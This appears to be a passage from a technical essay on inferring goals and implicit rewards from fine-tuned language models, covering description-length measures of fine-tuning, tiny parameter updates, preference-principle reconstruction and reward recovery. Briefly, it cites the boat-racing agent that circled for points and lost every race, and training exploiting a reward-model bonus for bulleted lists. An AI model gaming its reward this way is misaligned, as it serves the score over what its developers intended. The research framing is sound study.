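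The constant per prompt agrees with Cao and colleagues' result. If we score each token instead of each whole completion, their formula for tasks of limited length, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\pi$ replaced by its ratio to the reference model, allows an arbitrary value $v$ for every partial text. When we add up the scores over a completion, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the value at the prompt if we set the value at the end to zero. That value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the same constant as in the implicit reward. Rewards on tokens can therefore vary much more than rewards on completions, even though both describe the same behavior.

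How much this settles depends on whether the tilt describes how the model was trained. If developers trained the model on a reward with a KL penalty, the form of the planner and the value of $\beta$ are facts about the training. If they trained it another way, such as by imitating examples, the tilt is a convention for expressing the difference between two models. A short implicit reward is still a short description of that difference, but we have less reason to call it a goal. In either case, the uniqueness of the implicit reward is not evidence that the model is rational.

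### Evidence from training and from inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy and the environment. Developers usually know more, because they chose the training data, the reward and the procedure. Repeatedly adjusting a network to raise a score doesn't usually make it expert at lowering that score. The training procedure is therefore good evidence about the reward's sign, and it rules out the flipped pair without any claim about description length.

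Training is weaker evidence for the exact content of the goal. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Someone who knew only what the designers wanted could describe it as an agent that wants to win the race and is very bad at it. Someone who knew the score it had trained on would describe it as good at collecting points. Knowing the training reward helps a lot here, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that pursues points from one that pursues something that always accompanied points during training, unless the two behave differently somewhere. The reply also means that the test no longer judges behavior alone, since two identical policies can have different training histories.

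We can also look inside the system for evidence of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a full house against Bob, who can beat her only if he has four tens. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confident play that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice is a program, its code might show which one she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below one half. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a neural network has no such names.

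Recovering a reward from behavior requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be learned from observation. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. No-free-lunch theorems apply to people too, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

The follow-up post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that such an assumption can be much shorter than the reward it selects. Its example is a rule that searches an agent's source code for one part that scores histories and another that uses the scores to choose actions. The rule then checks that the agent really acts by running the second part on the first. If the check succeeds, the rule returns the scoring part as the agent's reward. Otherwise it returns zero. The rule takes a few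 lines even if the reward takes billions of bits. But no program can carry out the check for all possible code, and the rule would return zero for a human brain. The post proposes looking for a longer rule that only has to work for people. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, the same writer guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

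The simplicity test already includes normative assumptions in this sense. For a tuned model, the assumptions are that the reference model is the right starting point, that the tuned model departs from it by a KL tilt, and that $\beta$ is positive. They take a few lines to state and are reasonable for a model that developers trained with a KL penalty.

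## How much information fine-tuning adds to a base model

The shortest implicit reward of a tuned model is about as long as a description of how the model differs from its reference. Researchers have recently started to measure that difference, and for some tasks a few hundred bytes or a few kilobytes are enough to describe it, while the models' parameters take up gigabytes.

The idea that fine-tuning adds little predates these measurements. Papers from 2018 and 2020 argued that large networks have a low "intrinsic dimension", so training can succeed while changing the weights in only a few directions. In 2021, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made this a practical method by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, usually less than 1% of the model's size. In 2023, LIMA made a good assistant by fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 examples. The paper proposed the *superficial alignment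 hypothesis*, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and later training mostly teaches it the right format for answers. Critics objected that "knowledge" and "format" had no precise meaning.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length. A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a function that scores outputs. Its *task complexity* at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least $\delta$:

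$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The conditional version, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, gives the program a model's weights $\theta$ for free. A program that solves 90% of school math problems from scratch has to understand English, so it is presumably very long. With the weights, it may only need to load the model and add a prompt. Up to a constant,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta)$$

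The first inequality holds because a program need not use the weights, and the second because it can include a copy of them. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate only the conditional length, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that performs the task without a model.

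Task complexity is the minimum of the conditional description length $K(\pi \mid \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all policies $\pi$ that reach the score, so a particular tuned model with that score may take far more bits to describe. The first term of Kosoy's measure of agency is the same kind of minimum, with expected utility in place of the score.

### Compressed examples, adapters and prompts

Any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the complexity, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues write many programs and keep the best ones. Some contain training examples, fine-tune the model on them when run, and then answer the questions. Others contain the weights of an adapter, the small add-on that LoRA trains. The rest don't change the model's weights and contain a prompt with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

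The starting model compresses the examples and prompts, so text that it assigns high probability adds almost nothing to the length. The length also includes the Python script, which is 2,080 to 8,376 bits long depending on the method, but not the software libraries that the script calls.

The starting models are SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion), all taken from the end of the first stage of pre-training. The tasks are GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; English-to-French translation, scored by overlap with human translations (BLEU); and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as "do not use commas".

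| Task and model | Score before | Program length | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| GSM8K, Olmo3 32B | at most 29.6% | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Translation, Olmo3 7B | 22.63 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |

On IFEval, all three models reach their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

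The shortest programs mostly use prompts, and a prompting script alone takes about 3,700 bits. Most of the 4,358-bit program is therefore probably code, leaving only about 650 bits for a compressed prompt. That program raises the score on the math problems by at least 42 points. The next six points take about 275 times as many bits, and much longer programs improve the score little further.

Programs that contain examples do best at medium lengths, and adapters do best at the longest. An earlier paper, BitDelta, compressed the difference between a tuned model and its starting model to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter would be 3 billion bits, while the whole math training set compresses to about 30 million.

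### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compare the same model at three stages: with random weights, after pre-training, and after post-training (the supervised and reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant). With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo3 7B solves 1.1% of the math problems. After pre-training, the best one solves 67.6% but takes about 5 million bits. The best result on IFEval takes about 25 million bits.

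For SmolLM3, the math score stops rising only when the program that modifies the base model reaches about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The model's three billion parameters take up 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a program of that length is essentially a complete replacement for the starting weights. But the fine-tuned weights came from training the starting model on a data set of about 30 million bits. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program that contains the data and repeats the run would be over a thousand times shorter. The complexity of the task is therefore probably much lower than 50 billion bits.

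After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improve the scores. The paper's conclusion gives the required length as less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits are 1.25 kilobytes. SmolLM3's best math score also rises, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training data included training problems for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may be part of the explanation.

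Post-training moves information into the weights, which the program can use without adding to its length. It doesn't make the total information small. Olmo3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, about 180 gigabytes of text, and none of it counts toward the program's length when the post-trained model is the starting point.

### Thirteen parameters

The shortest trained update comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Ordinary LoRA can't go this low, because its smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still has about 3 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix $W$ to

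$$W + U\Sigma R V^\top, \qquad \text{where } R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength. The main experiments keep only the two strongest patterns. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which determine how the update recombines the two patterns. Layers can share these numbers, so a whole network can be tuned with 13 of them, or even one.

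Anyone with the starting model can recompute the patterns and regenerate the $P_i$ from a random seed. The only trained information is 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits (26 bytes). This excludes the code that applies them. With a script like those of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the total would be a few thousand bits, similar to their shortest programs.

Morris and colleagues train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each problem, and training reinforces correct answers over incorrect ones. With an update of 13 parameters, the model solves 91% of the test problems, and with 120 it solves 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reaches only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes, and needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

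How much the 13 parameters added depends on the score before training, and the published figures conflict.

| GSM8K score | Model | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | Text of Morris and colleagues |
| 88.2% | Labeled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | Results table of Morris and colleagues |
| 88.2% | Qwen2.5-7B, the base model | Zeng and colleagues |
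| 91.6% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released | Qwen's own report |
| 91% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13 trained parameters | Text of Morris and colleagues |

The results table takes its starting and full-training rows from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained from the base model, so the 88.2% is not the chat model's score. The claim that 196 parameters keep 87% of the improvement from full training has the same problem, because it compares a tuned chat model with training that started from the base model.

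The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6% for the released chat model, which had already gone through supervised tuning, preference training on about 150,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning. The 13 parameters added 15 points under one test setup, but only raised the model to a score its developers had already measured under another. Different prompts or answer formats could explain the gap between the two setups. If so, the 26 bytes mainly taught the model to show an existing ability when asked in a particular way.

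Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, so that only its style has to change, for example toward longer answers. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) propose the same explanation for their results with LoRA, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a math competition from 23% to 43%. That model, too, had a head start, because its developers had trained it to imitate the reasoning of a larger one.

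Zeng and colleagues give a reason to doubt that only style changes. They let a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model make up to 128 attempts at each competition problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Reinforcement learning raised this score by 13 to 30 points, so it did more than favor correct answers the model could already find in a few attempts. But this result doesn't establish how many bits the change takes, because the run trained the whole model and a short description can also produce a large change in behavior.

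### Why reinforcement learning needs so few bits

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training by how much information each provides. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 7,500 problems with four answers each and three passes through the data provide at most 90,000 bits. A written solution contains many more than one bit, but some of that information is about wording and layout, and supervised training has no signal that separates the useful part from the rest.

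The same count limits the description length of any model trained this way, even if training changes all 7.6 billion parameters. If the computation is exactly repeatable, someone with the starting model, the problems, the code and the random seed could replay the run from the list of rewards. Describing the tuned model therefore takes at most about 90,000 more bits, or 11 kilobytes.

Reinforcement learning found a 208-bit update that reaches 91%, so 208 bits is an upper bound on the task's complexity at that level of performance. Supervised training fails at small update sizes, but that is a limitation of the training method and doesn't make the task more complex.

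Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately use this freedom. They train a larger LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning, train a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, and then round the small version's parameters to a few values. In mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries, the small version keeps 84% to 97% of the large one's performance and is on average 14,796 times more compressible. Morris and colleagues limit their claims to mathematics, so this extends the finding to other domains.

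Their theorem also gives a practical meaning to a short update. With many sampled answers per problem, the true average reward is unlikely to fall below the training average by more than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the length of the update in bits, $m$ is the number of training problems, $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of error, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of error, the margin is about 10 points. For an update of 1.2 million bits, it is over 700 points, which is no guarantee at all. A short update can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so a high training score must mostly come from something that carries over to new ones. In the earlier example with a million prompts, 208 bits would cover the random choices for only about 131 of them.

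### What the lengths leave out

All these lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried combining training examples with a few trained parameters but could not improve on their best programs. They say it is unclear whether their bounds are close to the true minimum or the method failed.

The lengths also exclude the search that found the program. The adapters for the math problems were trained on 395,000 examples, but only the final adapter counts. This is correct for a description length, which doesn't depend on how long the search took. But it means "26 bytes" describes only the result of training and greatly understates the effort. Teams that search harder will also tend to report shorter updates, even for the same model and task.

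The difference between matching a score and matching a distribution matters more for the simplicity test. Two models can solve the same 91% of math problems and differ in everything else, including how they write and what they refuse. The test concerns one policy's probabilities for all prompts, and an update of a few hundred bytes that matches a chat model's math score may reproduce little of the rest of its behavior. TinyLoRA gives a short, exact description of the model with those 13 numbers, but not of the fully trained model with a similar score.

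The result also depends on the starting model. Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama hardly improves with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have been pre-trained on similar problems. They also find that larger models need smaller updates. If earlier training had given Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a goal, that goal would be part of the reference and would add nothing to the 26 bytes. A short update shows that fine-tuning could have added only a goal with a short description, but it is little evidence about whether the finished model has goals.

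### A short change without a goal

Suppose someone replaces the 13 trained numbers with 13 random ones. The new model may do worse at mathematics, and nobody has tuned it toward anything. Describing its implicit reward still takes 208 bits plus code, the same as for the trained model. So we can't tell whether a change serves a purpose from how many bits it takes to describe the change from the reference.

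A change with an obvious purpose can raise the same problem. Suppose developers tune a model to answer only in French and change nothing else. We can describe the tuned model as pursuing a goal, with a reward of 1 for an answer in French and 0 for any other. If the reference model answers in French 1% of the time, the KL tilt with $\beta = 0.1$ answers in French about 99.5% of the time.

We can also describe it by a rule that draws answers from the reference model until one is in French. Both descriptions need a test for French and a few lines of code. The rule produces the reference model's distribution restricted to French answers, which the tilt also approaches as $\beta$ goes to zero. Neither description is meaningfully shorter, so a Bayesian comparison of agents and devices would give nearly even odds, apart from small differences in how the two are written down.

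Limiting computation doesn't favor the goal here either. Drawing answers until one is in French takes about a hundred tries, but an equally short rule, putting "Answer in French" before every prompt, takes only one. The prompted answers may be worded a little differently, but so may those of any model whose training only approximates the tilt. Writing in French requires almost no planning, because one can check the language of each sentence as it appears. The ambulance's goal of reaching the hospital was useful because it replaced thousands of turns, whereas the goal of answering in French replaces only one instruction.

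Kosoy's measure handles both cases correctly if we take the starting model as given. The shortest policy that achieves a goal equally well never needs more bits than the update and the code that applies it. With a 208-bit update, no goal can save more than 208 bits plus the length of that code. For the French model, the rule and the reward are about equally long, so the difference is close to zero.

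A goal explains more if it concerns something outside the model's own text. Suppose the developers instead reward the model when the *user's* next message is in French. Depending on the user, the model might ask a question in French, offer a lesson, or claim that a form accepts only French. The goal covers all of these behaviors, which no fixed phrase or language setting does. But the prompt "get the user to reply in French" might produce much the same behavior, since the reference model can already imitate how people persuade each other. This prompt is as short as the reward and specifies the same outcome, so either description would attribute a goal to the model. Relative to the reference model, describing the policy by its reward would still take no fewer bits than describing it by the prompt.

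## Whether a short reward explains a tuned model

Developers tune most chat models on a reward, so a short reward could plausibly explain what tuning adds, but there is little direct evidence that one does. Most experiments examine the training reward or the human judgments behind it. The simplicity test concerns the implicit reward, which describes what the tuned model does and can be long even if the training reward is short.

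### Checking summaries and writing them

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, but filling in a hard one may take an hour. Swamy and colleagues call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. The policy is the generator and the reward model is the verifier. They looked for such a gap in the task of summarizing Reddit posts.

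The study used Pythia, a family of open language models, and pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each tuned model's summaries with ones written by people. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tuned model won.

Swamy and colleagues tested how large a network is needed to write summaries and to judge them. They trained reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A policy wrote up to 25 summaries of a post, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and GPT-4o judged the pick. The three reward models did about equally well, whether the policy had 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. The larger policy did clearly better than the smaller one with every reward model. Judging these summaries therefore seems to need a smaller network than writing them.

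They also compared two kinds of reward model with the same network and the same data. One reads a whole summary and outputs a single number. The other adds up a policy's log-probabilities, so learning it amounts to learning a policy. The single-number model predicted people's choices on new pairs more accurately. We would expect this if a policy is more complicated than a reward, because the same number of examples would then leave more of the policy undetermined.

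If the reward is easier to learn, learning it separately should help the policy. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter policy directly on the preference pairs with DPO. The tuned policy then wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for another round of tuning. The reward model had learned from the same human judgments, so the extra round added no new information about what people prefer. The win rate still rose from 49.7% to 59.3%.

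They predicted that this gain would disappear on tasks where the reward is as complicated as the policy, and they built two such tasks. In one, the model writes two-word summaries. This is close to the case of single-token completions, where the policy needs no planning and is just the list of rewards after exponentiating and normalizing. Nobody had collected human judgments of two-word summaries, so GPT-4o wrote and ranked them.

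The other task keeps the usual length but changes the reward to ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a summary that a person wrote for the same post. The policy never sees the person's summary, so the simplest exact scorer would need a table with the human-written summary of every post. But a policy with that table could get a perfect score by copying the entry for each post. The reward and that policy are then the same table plus a few lines of code, much like the earlier reward for arranging tiles to match a record of coin tosses.

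| Task | Tuned directly | After the extra round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The gain shrank from 9.6 points to 1.3 on the two-word task and vanished on the ROUGE-L task. A second pass of direct tuning raised the ROUGE-L score to 0.358, so there was still room for improvement. One task reduced the gain by simplifying the policy and the other by complicating the reward, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

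But both results have other possible explanations. Twenty-five two-word summaries of the same post probably include many duplicates, which leaves the reward model fewer distinct summaries to choose from. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't predict the person's wording will rank summaries poorly, and training on poor rankings fails no matter how complicated the policy is. Swamy and colleagues claim only that their hypothesis survived more attempts to refute it than five alternatives did.

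Even if the hypothesis is right, the reward may not be short. A reward model of 1.4 billion parameters takes about 22 billion bits to store at 16 bits per parameter. The rule it has learned might fit on a page or might need most of those bits, and we can't find out which by comparing it with larger networks. The experiments also cover only summarization with fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that need long-range planning, but they did not test this.

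### Compressing preferences into principles

A more direct approach is to look for a description that people can read. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses for training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the judgments and searches for a list of principles that would reproduce them, treating this as a compression problem.

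Their method shows a language model pairs of responses along with people's choices, and asks for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then votes on every pair according to each principle, and the method keeps the principles whose votes match people's choices more often than not. Finally, a model given only the remaining principles predicts people's choices on pairs that weren't used to produce them.

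AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs of answers to instructions. The principles were derived from 65 of these pairs and tested on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well when given the principles as when only asked to choose the better answer. It already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so the principles added little.

To test whether the list of principles carries information, they reversed all the labels, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. In a larger version with 324 pairs for each purpose, the figures were 34% and 61%. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

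The one-line rule "pick the answer that GPT-4o would normally reject" is shorter than the principles and would fit the reversed labels better in both experiments. It would agree with about 73% of the labels in the small experiment and 66% in the large one. Findeis and colleagues include a reversed judge among their baselines, and their main aim was to make preferences readable, which the one-line rule doesn't do.

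In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested lists of up to 30 principles on three collections of preferences with six language model setups. A language model applying the principles predicted 64.5% of the choices on unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined method for finding principles raised this to 65.5%.

A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple majority vote over the same principles, the two procedures agreed on only 73% of the pairs, or 78% with the refined principles. When two language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favored about 73% of the time. A single model's answers agreed across repeated runs about 80% of the time. Some of what looks like the list's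 accuracy therefore comes from the preferences of the model applying it.

We can estimate how much such a list compresses the choices. Recording a choice without any principles takes 1 bit. If a list predicts 65.5% of choices correctly, with the same error rate for every pair, an ideal code needs about 0.93 bits per choice, so the list saves 0.07 bits. If each of the 30 principles takes about 100 bits to state, the list makes up for its own length only after about 43,000 choices, even without counting the length of the language model that applies it. People's choices are partly inconsistent, so no description could save the whole bit, but a list with 65.5% accuracy still leaves most of the information in the choices unexplained.

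In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report a far higher figure, but for a different measure. They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices that users made between two chatbots. It produced 4,469 different reasons, and 21 categories cover more than 89% of them. The most common were clarity, which appeared in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39%, and accuracy in 29%.

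GPT-4o knew which answer had won when it suggested a reason, and finding a reason for a known choice is much easier than predicting the choice. Thoroughness and conciseness are both among the 21 categories, and they often favor opposite answers, so the list can account for either outcome. In a follow-up, 50 people who also saw which answer had won chose among possible reasons, and they selected "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. This is good evidence that the categories cover most of the reasons people would give, but it doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices.

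Researchers have also used *sparse autoencoders* to look for readable parts inside reward models. These tools re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from such features. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers from people and models, four of the ten most important features in the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it concern whether a statement is correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorts features by whether they match or conflict with human preferences, and one of the matching features responds to themes of privacy and respect.

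Given the network and its autoencoder, a reward made of ten such features could take only about 330 bits to describe, because naming one of about 100,000 features takes 17 bits and its weight takes 16. GPT-4o wrote the labels for the second of these models from texts that activate each feature. Each label is therefore an approximate summary, and a reward computed from the labels alone might behave quite differently from one computed from the features.

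### Recovering a reward from a tuned model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then set the classifier aside and tried to infer a reward from the tuned models by inverse reinforcement learning.

The candidate rewards are short if the length of the original network isn't counted. The network turns a text into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The smaller model uses 512 numbers, so its reward takes about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Training adjusts only the weights, to make non-toxic text from the tuned model score higher than toxic text from the untuned one. The penalty doubles when the order is wrong.

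On 500 new sentences, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic ones with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Joselowitz and colleagues then used these rewards to tune new models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before tuning, 6.7% after tuning with the original reward and 6.2% after tuning with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original reward had barely changed the larger model, so there was little effect to reproduce.

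This is the most direct attempt among these studies to extract a short reward from a tuned model, but the accuracy figures measure how well the reward detects toxicity. Joselowitz and colleagues derived the reward from examples already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, and scored it on sentences sorted the same way. This procedure would probably have produced a toxicity detector even if the tuned model had also learned something else, such as avoiding certain topics or giving shorter answers.

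A simpler exercise in the same paper used sentences of the form "The *entity* is *adjective*", with a training reward that was little more than a list of good and bad adjectives. The method recovered even this very short reward imperfectly. The recovered reward's ranking of the sentences had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.40 with the true reward's ranking, where 1 would mean identical order.

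Over 60 rounds of training, the method also produced 60 reward models, and Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classify about equally well. Some punish toxic text heavily, while others mostly reward harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, since each model may reflect a different human preference. For the implicit reward, though, the variety only reflects how weakly the method constrains its result. The two models and $\beta$ fix the implicit reward up to a constant per prompt, so among rewards that differ by more than such a constant, at most one can be right.

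### From the training reward to the implicit reward

We can write the difference between the two rewards exactly. Let $r$ be the training reward, $\pi^*$ the exact KL tilt of the reference model by $r$, and $\pi$ the model that training actually produced. Up to a constant per prompt, the implicit reward of $\pi$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The last term records the model's departures from the tilt, and describing them can take far more bits than the training reward does.

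The departures are partly due to training that stops before the policy reaches the tilt. Stopping early need not complicate the reward. In the example with three completions, where the training reward is 1 for the second one, a model that has moved halfway on every prompt has an implicit reward of 0.5 for the second completion. This reward still takes one line to write, and the result is the same as tuning with a larger $\beta$. In real training, the model moves at different speeds on different prompts, so a description of the implicit reward must also include how far the model has moved on each kind of prompt. Swamy and colleagues' policy had a win rate of 49.7% after one pass through the preference pairs and 52.2% after two. These two policies have different implicit rewards, although the data and the training objective were the same.

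Flaws in the reward also make it longer. Suppose that developers want helpful answers, but their reward model gives an extra point to any answer with a bulleted list. The exact tilt would favor lists too, so the applied reward is already longer than the developers' description of it. Training then magnifies the flaws that the model finds, because it reinforces only answers that the model tries. If the model finds the list bonus early, it may use lists almost everywhere. If it never tries another exploitable format, the implicit reward will include no bonus for that format, even though the reward model would have scored it highly.

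A third source of departures is generalization. Suppose developers reward politeness but train only on English prompts. One model becomes polite in every language and another only in English. Both reach the same training score, but their implicit rewards are "be polite" and "be polite in English". The training reward also scores rude French answers, but no training step used those scores. A model's behavior in French depends on how the network extends what it learned, and the result could just as well be a complicated mixture.

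Joselowitz and colleagues could not recover the training reward when they repeated their procedure on models whose toxicity training had gone badly. These models often mixed toxic and harmless elements in their outputs. The reward they inferred from the 70-million-parameter model classified sentences with 50% accuracy, no better than chance, and gave toxic and non-toxic sentences nearly the same average score (406.15 and 407.34). Tuning a new model with this reward raised the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 16.5%.

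The training was still meant to make the models' text less toxic, so someone who knew only that goal would have described these models wrongly. But the case doesn't establish what their implicit reward was. The method had to learn from noisy samples and might have missed a pattern that the models' exact probabilities would have revealed.

### A test on unseen prompts

A test based on the formulas for the KL tilt would need a tuned model $\pi$, its reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a set of prompts not used for any fitting. It would not need the toxicity labels or the language model judges.

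Start by writing down a short reward $s$, either as a program or as a sentence for a fixed judge, and count its bits. Tilt the reference model by $s$ to get a predicted model $\pi_s$, choosing only the number $\beta$ on a separate set of prompts. Then measure how much of the difference between the tuned model and the reference the prediction accounts for:

$$F(s) = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_s)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[s(x,y)/\beta - \log Z_s(x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]}$$

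The divergences are averages over the unseen prompts, and $Z_s(x)$ is the average of $\exp(s/\beta)$ over completions from the reference model. The numerator on the right is the log-ratio that the short reward predicts for the tuned model's completions, and the denominator is their actual log-ratio. If $F$ is 1, the short reward explains the whole change. If $F$ is 0, the reward does no better than assuming that tuning changed nothing, and if $F$ is negative, it does worse.

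The test distinguishes the two models in the earlier million-prompt example, which the KL divergence could not do. The short reward "1 for the second completion" gives an $F$ of 1 for the model that follows this rule and about 0.001 for the one with randomly drawn favorites, even with the best choice of $\beta$. A lookup table fitted to half of the second model's prompts would fail on the other half, because the random draws there are independent. Testing on unseen prompts also matters for principles. Clifford and colleagues tested a majority vote that, with their original method, predicted 69.5% of the choices on the pairs used to select the principles but only 60.7% on new pairs.

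A high $F$ is not enough to show that the tuned model has a goal, because a short rule without a reward might do just as well. Such a rule could add an instruction before every prompt, change the randomness of sampling or make a small edit to the output. It must assign a probability to each completion so that we can compute its $F$ by replacing $\pi_s$ with its distribution. A rule that forbids an answer gets an infinite penalty if the tuned model ever gives that answer, so the rule should leave a small probability for exceptions. The rule and the reward should get the same number of bits, and we should search for good rules as thoroughly as for good rewards.

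For the model tuned to answer in French, the reward and the instruction would probably both score close to 1. The reward should score higher than the instruction on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a reference model solves a certain kind of puzzle 20% of the time, the tuned model solves it 80% of the time, and tuning changed nothing else. A short checking program is enough to give a reward of 1 for each correct solution. With $\beta \approx 0.36$, the tilt also solves 80%, so $F$ is 1. If the best instruction of the same length, perhaps "check every step", raises the reference model's success rate only to 30%, the instruction's $F$ is about 0.36.

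As with the simplicity test itself, this advantage disappears if the rule may keep drawing answers until one passes the checker. Anyone who reports an $F$ should therefore state how much computation the rule may use and whether the tilt counts toward that limit.

If the reference model almost never produces a high-scoring answer, an estimate of $Z_s(x)$ from a few samples will be far off. Comparing two completions of the same prompt avoids this problem, because their log-ratios should differ by their score difference divided by $\beta$, whatever $Z_s(x)$ is.

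The published results address different parts of this test. Findeis and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues test short descriptions on unseen data, but they predict human choices. Their methods would apply to tuned models if the label for each pair of completions were the one whose probability tuning raised more, instead of the one that people preferred. The accuracy of a list of principles would then measure how well it predicts the direction of the change, but not its size. The one-line rules beat the principles on reversed labels, which suggests that such an experiment needs strong baselines.

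Joselowitz and colleagues have a tuned model, its reference and a reward of about a kilobyte, which is most of what the test requires. They score the reward by toxicity labels and by the toxicity of models tuned on it, not by the log-ratios. The reward could fairly be compared with an instruction to avoid toxic language, or with a kilobyte of forbidden words. The model is small enough that the comparison could run on an ordinary computer.

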